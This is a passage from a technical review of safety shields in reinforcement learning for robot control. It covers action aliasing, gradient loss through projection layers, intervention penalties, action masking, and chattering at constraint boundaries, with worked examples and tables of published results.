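Generalised advantage estimation sums these errors over later steps, weighting the error k steps ahead by (γλ)ᵏ, where λ is a chosen value between 0 and 1. The action doesn't appear in this calculation, only in log π, where the formula of Gros and colleagues uses the agent's proposed action in both designs. Markgraf and colleagues prove that two agents with the same initial weights, one in each design, therefore receive identical updates throughout training. Their analysis leaves out PPO and SAC, whose extra modifications would need separate derivations.

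For deterministic policies, the updates differ. With the shield in the environment, the critic trains on unsafe proposals as well as safe ones. With the shield in the policy, it trains only on executed actions, and the algorithm also has to project the next action whenever it calculates a target. With perfect critics, the two gradients would agree, as they do in the two-motor example. In practice, the critics are neural networks whose errors affect the two designs differently.

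### Why an imperfect critic can help

A critic has to learn the flat region from data, and most function approximators smooth over a sudden change of slope. In the example, the reward for the first thrust alone is −(min(u₁, 1) − 0.5)². It rises from −0.25 at u₁ = 0 to 0 at 0.5, falls back to −0.25 at 1, and stays there for larger values. A quadratic critic fitted by least squares to the rewards at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 has a slope of about −0.16 at u₁ = 1.8, where the true slope is zero. An agent that follows the critic's slope moves back into the safe set and stops at about 0.65, where the reward is about −0.02 instead of −0.25.

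When the shield is part of the policy, an imperfect critic can't help in this way. The geometry of the projection puts a zero in the Jacobian, which cancels the slope in that direction whatever the critic's estimate is. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that aliasing always affects the policy design, while its effect on the environment design depends on how accurate the critic is. Critic errors don't reliably help there, because a different fit could slope outwards and push the proposals further from the safe set.

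Moving the shield into the environment helps only if the algorithm does not differentiate through the environment. Some newer methods do, using simulators that supply exact derivatives of the physics, so their gradients pass through the projection wherever the designer puts it. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the first effective shield for such methods. The paper adapts existing differentiable shields by changing how they map actions and the gradients they return, and tests the adapted shields on three control tasks.

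### Early safety layers

The first differentiable shields in deep reinforcement learning worked well, and their designers did not report vanishing gradients. In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) built the projection from operations that a neural network library can differentiate. Their layer runs ten iterations of a standard solver for quadratic programs, which have a quadratic objective and linear constraints. They used it on a six-joint industrial arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, under 36 joint constraints and 20 collision constraints.

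However, they did not train the policy through the layer, leaving that for future work. They trained with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, and used simulation to compare ways of storing the data. An unshielded agent needed 5,350 episodes to reach an average reward of 700, and kept colliding with things. A shielded agent needed 4,950 episodes when it stored its proposed actions, and 3,250 when it stored both the proposed action, with a penalty, and the executed action. An agent that stored only executed actions never learned to reach the target, which is consistent with the biased gradient that an on-policy algorithm gets from such data. In one test on the real robot, the arm trained for six hours without touching the obstacle, which was a cake.

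Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, found a much cheaper layer. They assume that a safety signal, such as a temperature, changes linearly with the action over one step:

next signal ≈ current signal + g(s)ᵀu,

where a small neural network, trained beforehand on random actions, supplies the vector g(s). If at most one constraint is active at a time, the projection needs no solver. The layer divides the predicted excess over the limit by gᵀg and subtracts that multiple of g from the proposal.

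For example, suppose the signal is 20, the limit is 22 and g = (2, 1). The proposal (1.5, 1) would raise the signal to 24, an excess of 2. Since gᵀg = 5, the layer subtracts 0.4 × (2, 1) and executes (0.7, 0.6), which brings the signal to 22. The proposal (3.5, 2) would raise it to 29, so the layer subtracts 1.4 × (2, 1) and again executes (0.7, 0.6). The formula is differentiable almost everywhere, as Dalal and colleagues point out, but its derivative in the direction of g is zero whenever the layer intervenes.

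This did not prevent learning in their experiments. They trained DDPG on four simulated tasks, with ten runs per task. In each task, a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without leaving a bounded region. The agents with the layer never broke a constraint and learned faster than those without it. In the two spaceship tasks, they were the only ones that learned a reasonable policy. These tasks probably suited the method. In the ball tasks, for instance, the targets were always at least 0.2 from the walls, while the layer was set to keep the ball 0.1 away, so a good policy rarely needed correcting.

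### When the gradient nearly disappears

Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) identified and measured the problem in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*. One of their tasks was to distribute 150 bikes among five stations, each with room for 35. They trained DDPG through a differentiable projection layer and recorded the gradient on both sides of it. The gradient with respect to the executed actions was never zero, but the gradient with respect to the proposed actions was close to zero for most of training, and the agent learned almost nothing.

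The shape of the safe set probably made this task especially difficult. The bike counts have to add up to exactly 150, so almost any output of an untrained network breaks a constraint. The stations have room for only 175 bikes, which leaves 25 empty spaces to distribute. The set is so small that projection is likely to move a distant proposal to an edge or a corner, where little or none of the gradient remains.

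Their remedy avoids differentiating the projection. At each update, the algorithm

1. projects the proposal and calculates the critic's slope at the resulting safe action,
2. finds the safe action that lies furthest in the direction of that slope,
3. moves the projected action a small fraction of the way towards it, which gives a reference action,
4. trains the network to bring its proposal closer to the reference action.

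The second and third steps come from the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard technique for constrained optimisation. In the two-motor example, let both thrusts range from 0 to 1. The proposal (1.8, 0.9) becomes (1, 0.9), where the slope is (−1, −0.8). The furthest safe action in that direction is (0, 0), and moving a tenth of the way there gives the reference action (0.9, 0.81). The network therefore lowers both parts of its proposal, including the first, which projection had frozen. If the reward peaked at x₁ = 1.5, the first part of the reference action would be 1, so the proposals would move to the boundary instead of drifting outwards.

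Lin and colleagues prove that a simple version of the method, which stores a separate action for each state and uses exact action values, never makes the policy worse and approaches a policy that no small safe change improves. For neural networks, they rely on experiments. The table shows returns at the end of training, averaged over five runs, where higher is better.

| Method | Bike sharing | Network traffic | Two-joint arm | Running robot |
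|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG with projection | −16,123 | 1,514 | −11.15 | 2,747 |
| DDPG with a differentiable layer | −16,686 | 1,668 | −7.25 | 1,399 |
| Frank–Wolfe method | −15,132 | 13,771 | −4.76 | 6,513 |

The differentiable layer came closest to the Frank–Wolfe method on the arm task. Lin and colleagues attribute this to fewer unsafe proposals in that task. The arm's safe set is also a disc, which has no corners, so the Jacobian is never entirely zero.

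The first row, however, is a weak baseline. Its critic is trained on executed actions, but its policy is updated using the critic's gradient at the proposed action, where the critic often has no data. The table omits the simplest consistent alternative: treating the shield as part of the environment and training the critic on proposed actions.

*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) tested this alternative with TD3 and SAC on a range of simulated robots. The alternative performed about as well as the specialised algorithms. Differentiable projection layers did no better and could take a long time to run.

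### Replacing the closest action with another one

Kasaura and colleagues see no inherent need for a shield to choose the closest safe action, because an agent can learn to adjust its proposals to whatever the shield does with them. They tested two alternatives that use a central point of the safe set. The first, α-projection, moves an unsafe proposal straight towards the centre until it reaches the boundary. With both thrusts between 0 and 1 and the centre at (0.5, 0.5), the proposal (1.8, 0.9) becomes about (1, 0.65), while (3.1, 0.9) becomes about (1, 0.58). Ordinary projection would have made these two proposals aliases by mapping both to (1, 0.9).

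α-projection still loses a direction, though, because all unsafe proposals on the same ray from the centre lead to the same action. The gradient that remains does not necessarily lead back to the safe set either. In the example, raising u₁ from 1.8 to 3.1 brings the second part of the executed action closer to its best value of 0.5, so the agent learns to propose a larger first thrust, even though a smaller one would eventually earn more.

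The second alternative, radial squashing, shrinks all actions towards the centre. If a proposal is d times as far from the centre as the boundary is in that direction, the executed action lies a fraction tanh(d) of the way to the boundary. This fraction keeps rising with d but never reaches 1, so no two proposals are aliases and the gradient never vanishes, though it becomes small when d is large. The proposal (1.8, 0.9) has d = 2.6, where the slope of tanh is only about 0.02. The method also changes proposals that are already safe. For example, it moves a proposal on the boundary to 76 percent of the distance from the centre to the boundary. Radial squashing is therefore not a perfect filter in Oh and colleagues' sense, and an agent whose best action lies on the boundary can only approach it.

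In the benchmark, both alternatives were competitive with the existing algorithms and needed less computing time. But they require a suitable central point for every state, which can itself take time to compute.

### The two designs compared on four tasks

The most direct comparison of the two designs comes from Markgraf and colleagues, who trained TD3 and A2C on four simulated tasks:

- keeping a pendulum upright,
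- holding a quadrotor at a fixed point with two thrusts,
- running a battery and a heat pump so that a building stays close to a set temperature at low cost,
- steering a small robot around three obstacles to a goal.

They tuned each algorithm's settings without a shield and kept them for all the shielded versions. The table gives the average return after training across seven runs, without penalties or other modifications. Values closer to zero are better. A2C has a single column because its results in the two designs were identical, as the theory predicts.

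| Task | TD3, shield in environment | TD3, shield in policy | A2C, either design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −177.1 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −66.1 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −26.5 | −14.1 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −19.5 |

With TD3, the environment design was clearly better on three tasks, and the two designs were about equal on the pendulum. The policy design did badly mainly because several of its runs never converged. Markgraf and colleagues take this as support for their argument that aliasing always affects the policy design, while errors in the critic can reduce its effect in the environment design.

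The results fit that explanation but do not test it directly, since nobody varied the critic's accuracy to see whether errors helped. In the quadrotor experiments, the shield still overrode the trained TD3 agent an average of 194 times with the environment design, compared with almost 200 with the policy design. This suggests that if critic errors did help the agent in the environment design, they did not do so by bringing most of its proposals back into the safe set.

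The environment design does not protect every algorithm. On the pendulum, the shield overrode A2C an average of 170 times, while TD3 hardly needed the shield in the same design. One possible reason is that A2C's critic does not depend on the action, so it gives the policy no misleading but useful slope to follow. But the two algorithms differ in many other ways, and A2C did better than TD3 on energy management and navigation.

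With extra loss terms or a separate critic for penalties, the policy design matched or outperformed the environment design, but it was still slow to train. Without these additions, it took 3.6 times as long to train as the environment design on navigation, 6 times as long on the pendulum, and about 12 times as long on the other two tasks. The environment design solves one projection for each action the agent takes. The policy design must also solve and differentiate a projection for the stored states in every training batch, which takes longest when the safety constraints are complicated. Markgraf and colleagues expect faster optimisation layers to reduce the difference.

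## What penalties for overrides do

The most common remedy for action aliasing is an intervention penalty, which makes proposing an unsafe action earn less than proposing the safe action that replaces it. But the agent then maximises its task reward minus these penalties, which can lead to different behaviour from maximising the task reward alone.

### Constant and proportional penalties

A constant penalty subtracts the same amount c for every override. A proportional penalty depends on the size of the correction, usually as

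w‖u − u_safe‖²,

where u is the proposed action, u_safe is the executed one and w is a weight. A safe proposal costs nothing under either rule.

In the two-motor example, the shield changes the proposal (1.8, 0.9) to (1, 0.9). Without a penalty, the reward has no slope in the first thrust at that proposal. A proportional penalty with w = 1 adds a slope of −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 in that direction, so the agent now lowers both thrusts.

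The added slope shrinks as the proposal approaches the limit, because squaring a small correction makes it tiny. An agent that followed the exact slope in small steps would approach the limit without crossing it, although the best action, (0.5, 0.5), lies well inside. Exploration noise can carry the agent across, as can a critic that smooths over the sudden change of slope at the limit.

When Kushwaha and Biron trained agents with the filter in the environment, aliasing completely stalled 4 of their 10 runs. Penalizing corrections removed the problem.

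### The speed example with noisy proposals

Suppose the agent in the speed example trains with the projecting shield and draws its proposals from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 0.2. Training adjusts m but not the standard deviation. For simplicity, proposals can take any value instead of stopping at 2.

A small increase in m raises every proposal by the same amount. For a proposal below 1, the reward −(u − 1.5)² then rises at a rate of 2(1.5 − u), or 1 + 2(1 − u). For a proposal above 1, the vehicle still drives at 1, so only the penalty w(u − 1)² changes, at a rate of 2w(u − 1). Let

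- p be the probability that a proposal falls below 1,
- B be the average of max(1 − u, 0), the shortfall below the limit,
- A be the average of max(u − 1, 0), the excess above it.

The expected reward, including the penalty, then changes with m at the rate

p + 2B − 2wA.

Without a penalty, this rate is positive for every m, so a higher mean is always better. Raising the mean makes noise less likely to push a proposal below 1 and slow the vehicle down, and the shield prevents proposals that are too high from lowering the reward.

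At m = 1, half of the proposals fall below the limit, and A and B both equal 0.2/√(2π), or about 0.080. The rate is zero when 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.16w, which gives w ≈ 4.13 if the unrounded values are used. Because A − B always equals m − 1, the best mean for w = 1 satisfies p = 2(m − 1), so m is about 1.13. The table adds two heavier weights. Its last two columns assume that after training the agent proposes the mean without noise, with the shield still on.

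| Weight w | Best mean proposal | Proposals overridden in training | Speed after training | Task reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rises without limit | Approaches 100% | 1 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 74% | 1 | −0.25 |
| 4.13 | 1.00 | 50% | 1 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 34% | 0.92 | −0.34 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 8% | 0.72 | −0.61 |

With a penalty weight above 4.13, the agent drives more slowly than safety requires. It keeps a margin so that noise in its proposed actions triggers fewer overrides, although the shield would have corrected those actions anyway.

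The right weight depends on the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.2, a weight of about 13.5 puts the mean at 1. With no noise, every positive weight gives the right answer, because a proposal of exactly 1 earns −0.25 and avoids the penalty.

A constant penalty of c = 0.33 also puts the best mean at 1 when the standard deviation is 0.2, but it works poorly if the agent starts far outside the safe range. At m = 1.5, the expected reward has a slope of only −0.02 with this penalty, compared with −0.99 for a proportional penalty with w = 1. At m = 2, the slopes are about −0.000002 and −2. Nearly every proposal there receives the same penalty c, which lowers the expected reward but leaves it almost flat.

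### Other forms of penalty

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that trains partly in a learned model. The method subtracts ‖u − u_safe‖ from the reward instead of the squared distance, so the penalty's slope stays the same right up to the boundary. It stores the proposed action for training the policy, since the penalty would otherwise be attached to a safe action, and separately stores the executed action for training the model.

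A penalty can also be capped so that a few large corrections don't outweigh the task reward. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) adds a term of the form exp(−d²/σ²) − 1 to a humanoid robot's reward, where d measures the correction to the joint torques and σ sets the scale. This term never falls below −1, but it flattens out for large corrections, and at d = 3σ its slope is less than a thousandth of its steepest value. A second term grows with the amount by which the proposed torques break a constraint, so it still has a slope where the first term is almost flat. A third term penalises the robot when the filter has to relax its own constraints to find a solution.

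An override may result from a mistake several steps earlier. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a person rather than an automatic shield intervenes while a robot performs a manipulation task. The method spreads the penalty over several steps before each intervention, with the largest share on the last step. It penalizes only the first few interventions in an episode, because the robot's only other reward is for success, and many penalties could outweigh it.

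### When a penalty changes the best behaviour

A penalty for overrides need not change what the agent does in the environment. Let J be a policy's expected task return and P its expected total penalty, so that the agent maximises J − P. A policy can achieve the highest J possible under the shield by proposing only actions that the shield allows, which makes P zero. No policy has a higher J or a lower P, so this one also maximises J − P, whatever the penalty's weight. Any other policy that maximises J − P must also avoid overrides.

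The penalty therefore removes the extra optimal proposals described earlier. In the speed example, an agent that always proposes 2 is optimal without a penalty, but with one it has to propose 1 to be optimal. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses similar reasoning to argue that an optimal agent should never trigger a correction. It adds that the penalty's weight still affects the agents that training actually produces.

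This reasoning holds only if the agent can avoid overrides without giving up the best behaviour. Permanent noise breaks this condition, as in the speed example, and can change an agent's route as well as its speed. The delivery robot from earlier earned 8.1 through a narrow corridor and 4.8 by a detour. Suppose its shield allows the corridor, but noisy steering triggers overrides there. If the expected penalties add up to more than 3.3, the robot learns to take the detour. If the engineers then remove the noise, the robot could drive through the corridor without overrides, but it has learned to avoid it.

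Overrides can also be unavoidable if the shield has a fallback action that the agent cannot choose, such as cutting the power. The shield may then reject every action the agent can propose in some states. A penalty discourages the agent from entering these states, even if passing through them is the best way to do the task.

Oh and colleagues argue that the learning algorithm can optimise the task reward alone because the filter handles safety. This holds for optimal policies, but Kushwaha and Biron's stalled runs show that an algorithm may not find such a policy without a penalty.

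### Training a quadrotor with a filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested three changes to training, separately and together:

1. The filter corrects the agent's actions during training.
2. The agent pays a penalty proportional to the squared correction.
3. Each episode starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan. If it cannot find one, the simulator draws another state.

The experiments used a predictive safety filter and trained PPO agents to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, along a figure eight in five seconds. A perfect flight would earn a reward of 250, but the position limits were 5 percent tighter than the figure, so the drone could not follow it exactly. Each method had five training runs, and each trained agent flew from 100 safe starting points.

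Combining all three changes gave the best return and the fewest violations in training. Filtering nearly eliminated violations, safe starts made learning much faster, and the penalty raised the return and made the controls smoother.

*Safety Filtering While Training* then varied the penalty weight with all three changes in place. The comparison agents trained without any of the changes, and some received a constant penalty for each constraint violation. A lower rate of change in the inputs indicates less chattering and jerkiness.

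| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of change of inputs | Training steps with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
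| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

Returns with the filter peaked at a penalty weight of 1 and fell by about 5 percent at 100, in line with the speed example. The best filtered agent beat the best unfiltered one by about 2 percent, but these differences are small given that results varied by about 14 points either way. The gain in safety during training was much larger. The few remaining violations occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let the filter relax its constraints when it could not satisfy them all.

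The penalty weight had a far greater effect on how much the agents depended on the filter. Without the filter, agents trained with weights of 0.1 and 1 could barely follow the figure. Those trained with weights of 10 and 100 earned about as much reward as they had with it, but they still broke constraints.

The agents trained with filtering and safe starts needed 2.5 times fewer steps than the standard agent to pass a return of 200. But all three changes together made each step five times slower, so training in a fast simulator would not take less time. Needing fewer steps is more valuable on a real robot, where the steps themselves are slow and costly.

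In a second experiment, agents trained in a more detailed simulation and then flew a real Crazyflie twice around a flat figure of eight, with the filter on. Each agent made five flights, and the highest possible return was 375.

| Training | Return on the real drone | Rate of change of inputs | Training steps with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
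| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

The filtered agent with weight 1 earned 20 percent more reward than the agent with neither a filter nor a penalty, but only about 1 percent more than the agent with a simple violation penalty. If violations in a simulator do no harm, the simple penalty is a serious alternative. The filter was also less reliable here than in the first experiment. The constraints were relaxed, the drone's dynamics were changed at random during training, and the filter allowed for model errors of up to 0.0515, while the largest measured error was 0.1267.

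### Penalties when the shield is part of the policy

Adding a penalty to the reward does not solve the problem if the shield is the last layer of the policy network, because the projection also removes the direction the penalty was meant to restore. Markgraf and colleagues tested two ways to avoid this.

The first, a per-sample loss, adds w‖u − u_safe‖² directly to the policy network's loss. The gradient of this term does not pass through the projection. However, it reflects only the current correction and is zero once the proposed action reaches the boundary of the safe set, so it cannot move the proposal towards a better action inside the set.

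The second, which they introduced, is a penalty critic. This separate network estimates the total of current and future penalties for each proposal, using the target

w‖u − u_safe‖² + γQ_pen(s′, u′),

where u′ is the next proposal. The policy then follows the task critic's slope through the projection, minus the penalty critic's slope at the proposal itself. The agent can therefore learn to avoid a harmless-looking action that leads to corrections later. If an action triggers a penalty of 1 on each of the next three steps, for instance, a discount factor of 0.9 adds 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44 to its estimated cost. The per-sample loss adds nothing.

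Markgraf and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 on the four tasks described earlier. The table shows the average returns for TD3 with the best weight for each method and task.

| Task | Environment, no penalty | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, no correction | Policy, per-sample loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
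| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |

Both corrections helped the policy design on every task. The penalty critic did best on tasks where performing well mostly coincides with staying safe. In the navigation task, an obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal, so the best safe action is usually on the boundary. The per-sample loss leads the policy directly to that boundary, and it did better than the penalty critic on this task.

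With the shield in the environment, the reward penalty for overrides clearly helped only on the quadrotor, where it also cut the average number of overrides from 194 to 46. On the pendulum and in energy management, every penalty weight tested lowered the average return. In energy management, a weight of 1 eliminated overrides but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1, so fewer overrides are not evidence of a better policy.

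These comparisons somewhat favour the corrected methods, because each was tried with four weights while the uncorrected ones had a single setting. Many differences are also small compared with the variation between runs.

A2C benefited much more on the pendulum. A penalty with w = 0.5 raised its return from −177.1 to −24.6, but w = 2 gave only −156.4. Navigation was the exception, because every correction made A2C worse. Without a penalty, its return was −19.5, with 57 overrides on average. With w = 0.1, the return fell to −22.0. With w = 2, it fell to −56.1, and the shield overrode A2C 100 times in every test. Markgraf and colleagues point to the difficulty of balancing the task against safety and to A2C's already strong performance, but neither explains why a heavier penalty led to more overrides.

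A reward penalty adds almost no computation, while the corrected policy designs took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long to train as the environment design. The corrected policy designs are therefore hard to justify when a reward penalty works about as well, as it did on the quadrotor.

### Ending the episode at an override

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses a much harsher penalty to train policies that can eventually run without a shield. In its method, SAILR, an override ends the episode for the learning algorithm. The agent receives −1 and loses all later rewards, which lie between 0 and 1 per step. A backup policy then takes over and keeps the system safe, but the agent does not learn from what happens next. It therefore loses the benefit of the longer episodes that other shields provide.

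The shield intervenes if the risk of the proposed action exceeds the risk of following the backup policy from the same state by more than a threshold η. It therefore still lets the agent act in states where even the backup policy is likely to fail, because intervening would not help there. A shield with a fixed limit on risk could block every action in those states.

SAILR's guarantees depend on how close the agent comes to the best return in this modified environment. Suppose it comes within ε, and an override costs R. Then Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for the policy running without the shield:

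- Its return is at most (R + 1/(1 − γ)) × P + ε below that of any chosen comparison policy, where P is the discounted probability that the comparison policy would trigger an override.
- Its discounted probability of failure is at most that of the same policy with the shield, plus ε/R.

If the shield's risk estimates are conservative, the shielded policy's failure probability is at most η/(1 − γ) plus the estimated risk of following the backup policy from the start.

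The guarantee depends on the size of the penalty, R. With γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100, so an agent within 1 percent of that maximum may have ε = 1. With R = 1, the second bound then allows a failure probability of 1 and guarantees nothing. With R = 100, the same ε adds at most 0.01 to the failure probability. The factor in front of P roughly doubles, from 101 to 200, so judging by the bound alone, a large penalty seems worthwhile. But the proof does not cover how the penalty affects learning, and a large one may increase ε.

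Wagener and colleagues also prove that an optimal policy in the modified environment never triggers an override, however small the penalty, if every blocked action has an allowed alternative in the same state. Their own rule has this property. Without such alternatives, an agent can collect enough reward before an unavoidable override to make up for the penalty. For example, with γ = 0.9, a route that earns 1 on each of five steps and then ends in such an override is worth about 3.5 (4.1 in discounted reward minus a discounted penalty of 0.6), while a safe route that earns 0.2 per step forever is worth 2.

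An experiment with a half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, fits this explanation. The agent earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. One shield used a simple rule that predicted the height after the next action. It prevented every violation during training, but the policies trained with it were consistently unsafe when it was removed. Shields that planned several steps ahead produced policies that were safe without them. Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule probably failed because it sometimes left the agent with no allowed alternative.

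In this task and another with a point robot, SAILR had far fewer violations during training than three methods based on cost limits, including CPO. On the half-cheetah, its return after training was comparable to CPO's.

A policy can also learn to do without a filter by copying the filter's corrections. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains agents to imitate the safe actions that the filter executed, giving more weight to those that led to good results. It also multiplies each example's weight by 1 + 5k, where k is the size of the correction as a fraction of the largest possible action, capped at 1, so the largest corrections count six times as much as actions the filter left unchanged. It adds a penalty when the policy's own action would break a constraint.

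### Mapping every proposal into the safe set

If a shield maps each proposal to a different safe action, there is no aliasing for a penalty to correct. The radial squashing that Kasaura and colleagues tested does this, but its slope becomes very small for distant proposals. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) uses a gentler curve for robots whose actions may change only by a limited amount per step. For each part of the action, it executes

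previous action + R × u/√(1 + u²),

where R is the largest change allowed in the proposed direction. If the previous action was 0.9, the upper limit is 1 and the action may change by at most 0.2 per step, then R is 0.1 for increases. A proposal of u = 1 gives 0.97, and no proposal can exceed 1. At u = 5, the curve's slope is about 0.0075, compared with 0.0002 for the tanh function in radial squashing. The method treats each part of the action separately, so it does not handle a limit on, say, the sum of two thrusts.

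*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extends masking to continuous safe sets of any convex shape. Its ray mask draws a line from the centre of the safe set through the proposed action, then shrinks distances along that line so that the edge of the full action range maps to the edge of the safe set. In the speed example, the safe speeds are centred at 0.5. A proposal of 2 becomes 1, 1.7 becomes 0.9, and 1 becomes 0.67. Above the centre the slope is always one third, so the gradient never vanishes. Unlike radial squashing, the mask can also output the limit itself.

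The ray mask's correction for the change of variables does not depend on the policy's weights. Stolz and colleagues prove that the policy gradient therefore has the same form with the mask as without it. It also makes no difference to PPO whether the mask is treated as part of the policy or the environment.

The generator mask works with zonotopes, shapes made by adding line segments around a centre. The agent chooses how far to go along each segment, from −1 to 1, and the mask adds up the results. There are usually more segments than parts of the action, so different choices can produce the same action, and the gradient needs its own formula.

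The distributional mask is closest to ordinary masking. It sets the policy's density to zero outside the safe set and rescales the rest. Sampling from this distribution requires a random walk whose length grows with the cube of the number of action dimensions. Stolz and colleagues also left out part of the gradient because it was too hard to compute, which introduces a bias.

On four tasks, they compared PPO trained with each mask against ordinary PPO and a shield that replaces blocked actions at random. Each result is an average over ten training runs, and higher returns are better. In the walker task, the constraint was a limit on total motor power instead of a safety rule.

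| Method | Reaching a goal past an obstacle | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | Not tested |

The masks did much better than random replacement on the first and last tasks and about the same on the quadrotors. Stolz and colleagues suggest, based on the first three tasks, that masking has an advantage when the allowed set is not too small, but the advantage was very large on the walker, which had the smallest allowed set, at about 8 percent of the action range. Stolz and colleagues did not test projection or an intervention penalty, so the results do not show whether a mask works better than a well-chosen penalty.

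On the walker, training with the generator mask took 1.6 times as long as ordinary PPO, and training with the ray mask took 2.7 times as long. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long, so it has no result. All three masks require a convex safe set at every step. If a robot can pass an obstacle straight ahead on either side, it has two separate ranges of safe steering angles, and each mask can cover only one.

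## Why agents press against the boundary and chatter

Many shielded agents spend much of their time at the edge of the safe set, sometimes because the task is best done there and sometimes as a side effect of training. This causes the most trouble when the agent repeatedly heads for the limit and the shield pushes it back each time. Engineers call this rapid switching between the agent's action and the shield's correction "chattering."

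### Three reasons for operating at the limit

The best safe behaviour may lie at the limit, as it does in the speed example. The agent may also have no reason to keep a margin, because the shield prevents the accidents it would learn from. Or the agent may never have adapted to the shield, because it trained without one or its algorithm doesn't account for overrides.

All three causes leave the agent close to the boundary, so its distance from the boundary isn't enough to identify the cause. The override rate and the size of the corrections help narrow down the possibilities. Suppose three agents in the speed example propose speeds of 1, 1.7 and 1.5, and the projecting shield makes them all drive at 1. The first has found the best safe speed and triggers no overrides. The second trained with the shield and learned to propose an arbitrary unsafe speed. The third trained without a shield and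 proposes the best unsafe speed. The shield overrides the second and third agents at every step, so telling them apart requires an experiment.

| Possible cause | Typical overrides | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best safe behaviour is at the limit | Few and small, mostly from noise | Tighten the limit slightly and retrain | Task return falls |
| The agent has no reason to keep a margin | Frequent, of arbitrary size | Continue training with a small intervention penalty | Overrides fall, task return stays the same |
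| The agent has not adapted to the shield | Frequent, largest where the task pulls across the limit | Continue training behind the shield | Task return rises |

In the speed example, lowering the limit to 0.9 reduces the best return from −0.25 to −0.36, so the agent does best at the limit. In the two-motor example, an agent that projection has trapped at (1, 0.5) would earn −0.16 instead of −0.25 if the limit fell to 0.9. That agent is at the boundary only because its gradient vanished.

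The third test works only if ignoring the shield reduces the agent's reward. An agent that proposes 1.5 can still increase its reward behind the stopping shield, but it already earns the maximum behind the projecting shield.

A quicker check is to run the agent with and without its shield. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, adding the filter lowered the returns of agents trained without it, but not of agents trained with it. This check can mislead, though, because if crashes aren't penalized, the agent that proposes 1.7 also earns more without the shield, even though it trained with one.

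### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an agent moves along a line, must not pass position 1.0, and always proposes a step of +0.1. The shield allows any step that ends at 1.0 or below, and otherwise executes a fallback step of −0.1. When the agent is at 0.9, the shield allows the step and the agent reaches 1.0. The next proposed step would take it to 1.1, so the shield moves it back to 0.9, and the cycle repeats.

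A projecting shield replaces an unsafe step with the closest safe one. At 1.0 the closest safe step is 0, so the agent stays where it is. The projecting shield overrides every proposal there, whereas the fallback shield overrides only every second one. But the agent doesn't chatter, because the executed action no longer changes. A high override rate therefore doesn't by itself indicate chattering.

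If the reward at each step equals the position, the cycling agent averages 0.95 per step and the agent at rest gets 1. An agent that trains behind the fallback shield can learn to propose 0 at the limit, which ends the cycle and gives it the same reward as it would get under projection.

Delay can make even the projecting shield chatter. If the shield receives each position one step late, its latest reading is still 0.9 when the agent arrives at 1.0, so it allows another full step and the agent crosses the limit. The agent's position then cycles through 1.1, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. With the fallback shield, the same delay widens the swing from 0.1 to 0.3, and the agent moves between 0.8 and 1.1.

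Lowering the shield's limit to 0.9 keeps the agent behind the projecting shield from passing 1.0, but the agent still swings, now between 0.8 and 1.0. A better solution is to calculate the current position by adding the last executed step to the old reading. The shield can then hold the agent still again, but this requires an accurate model of what the last step did.

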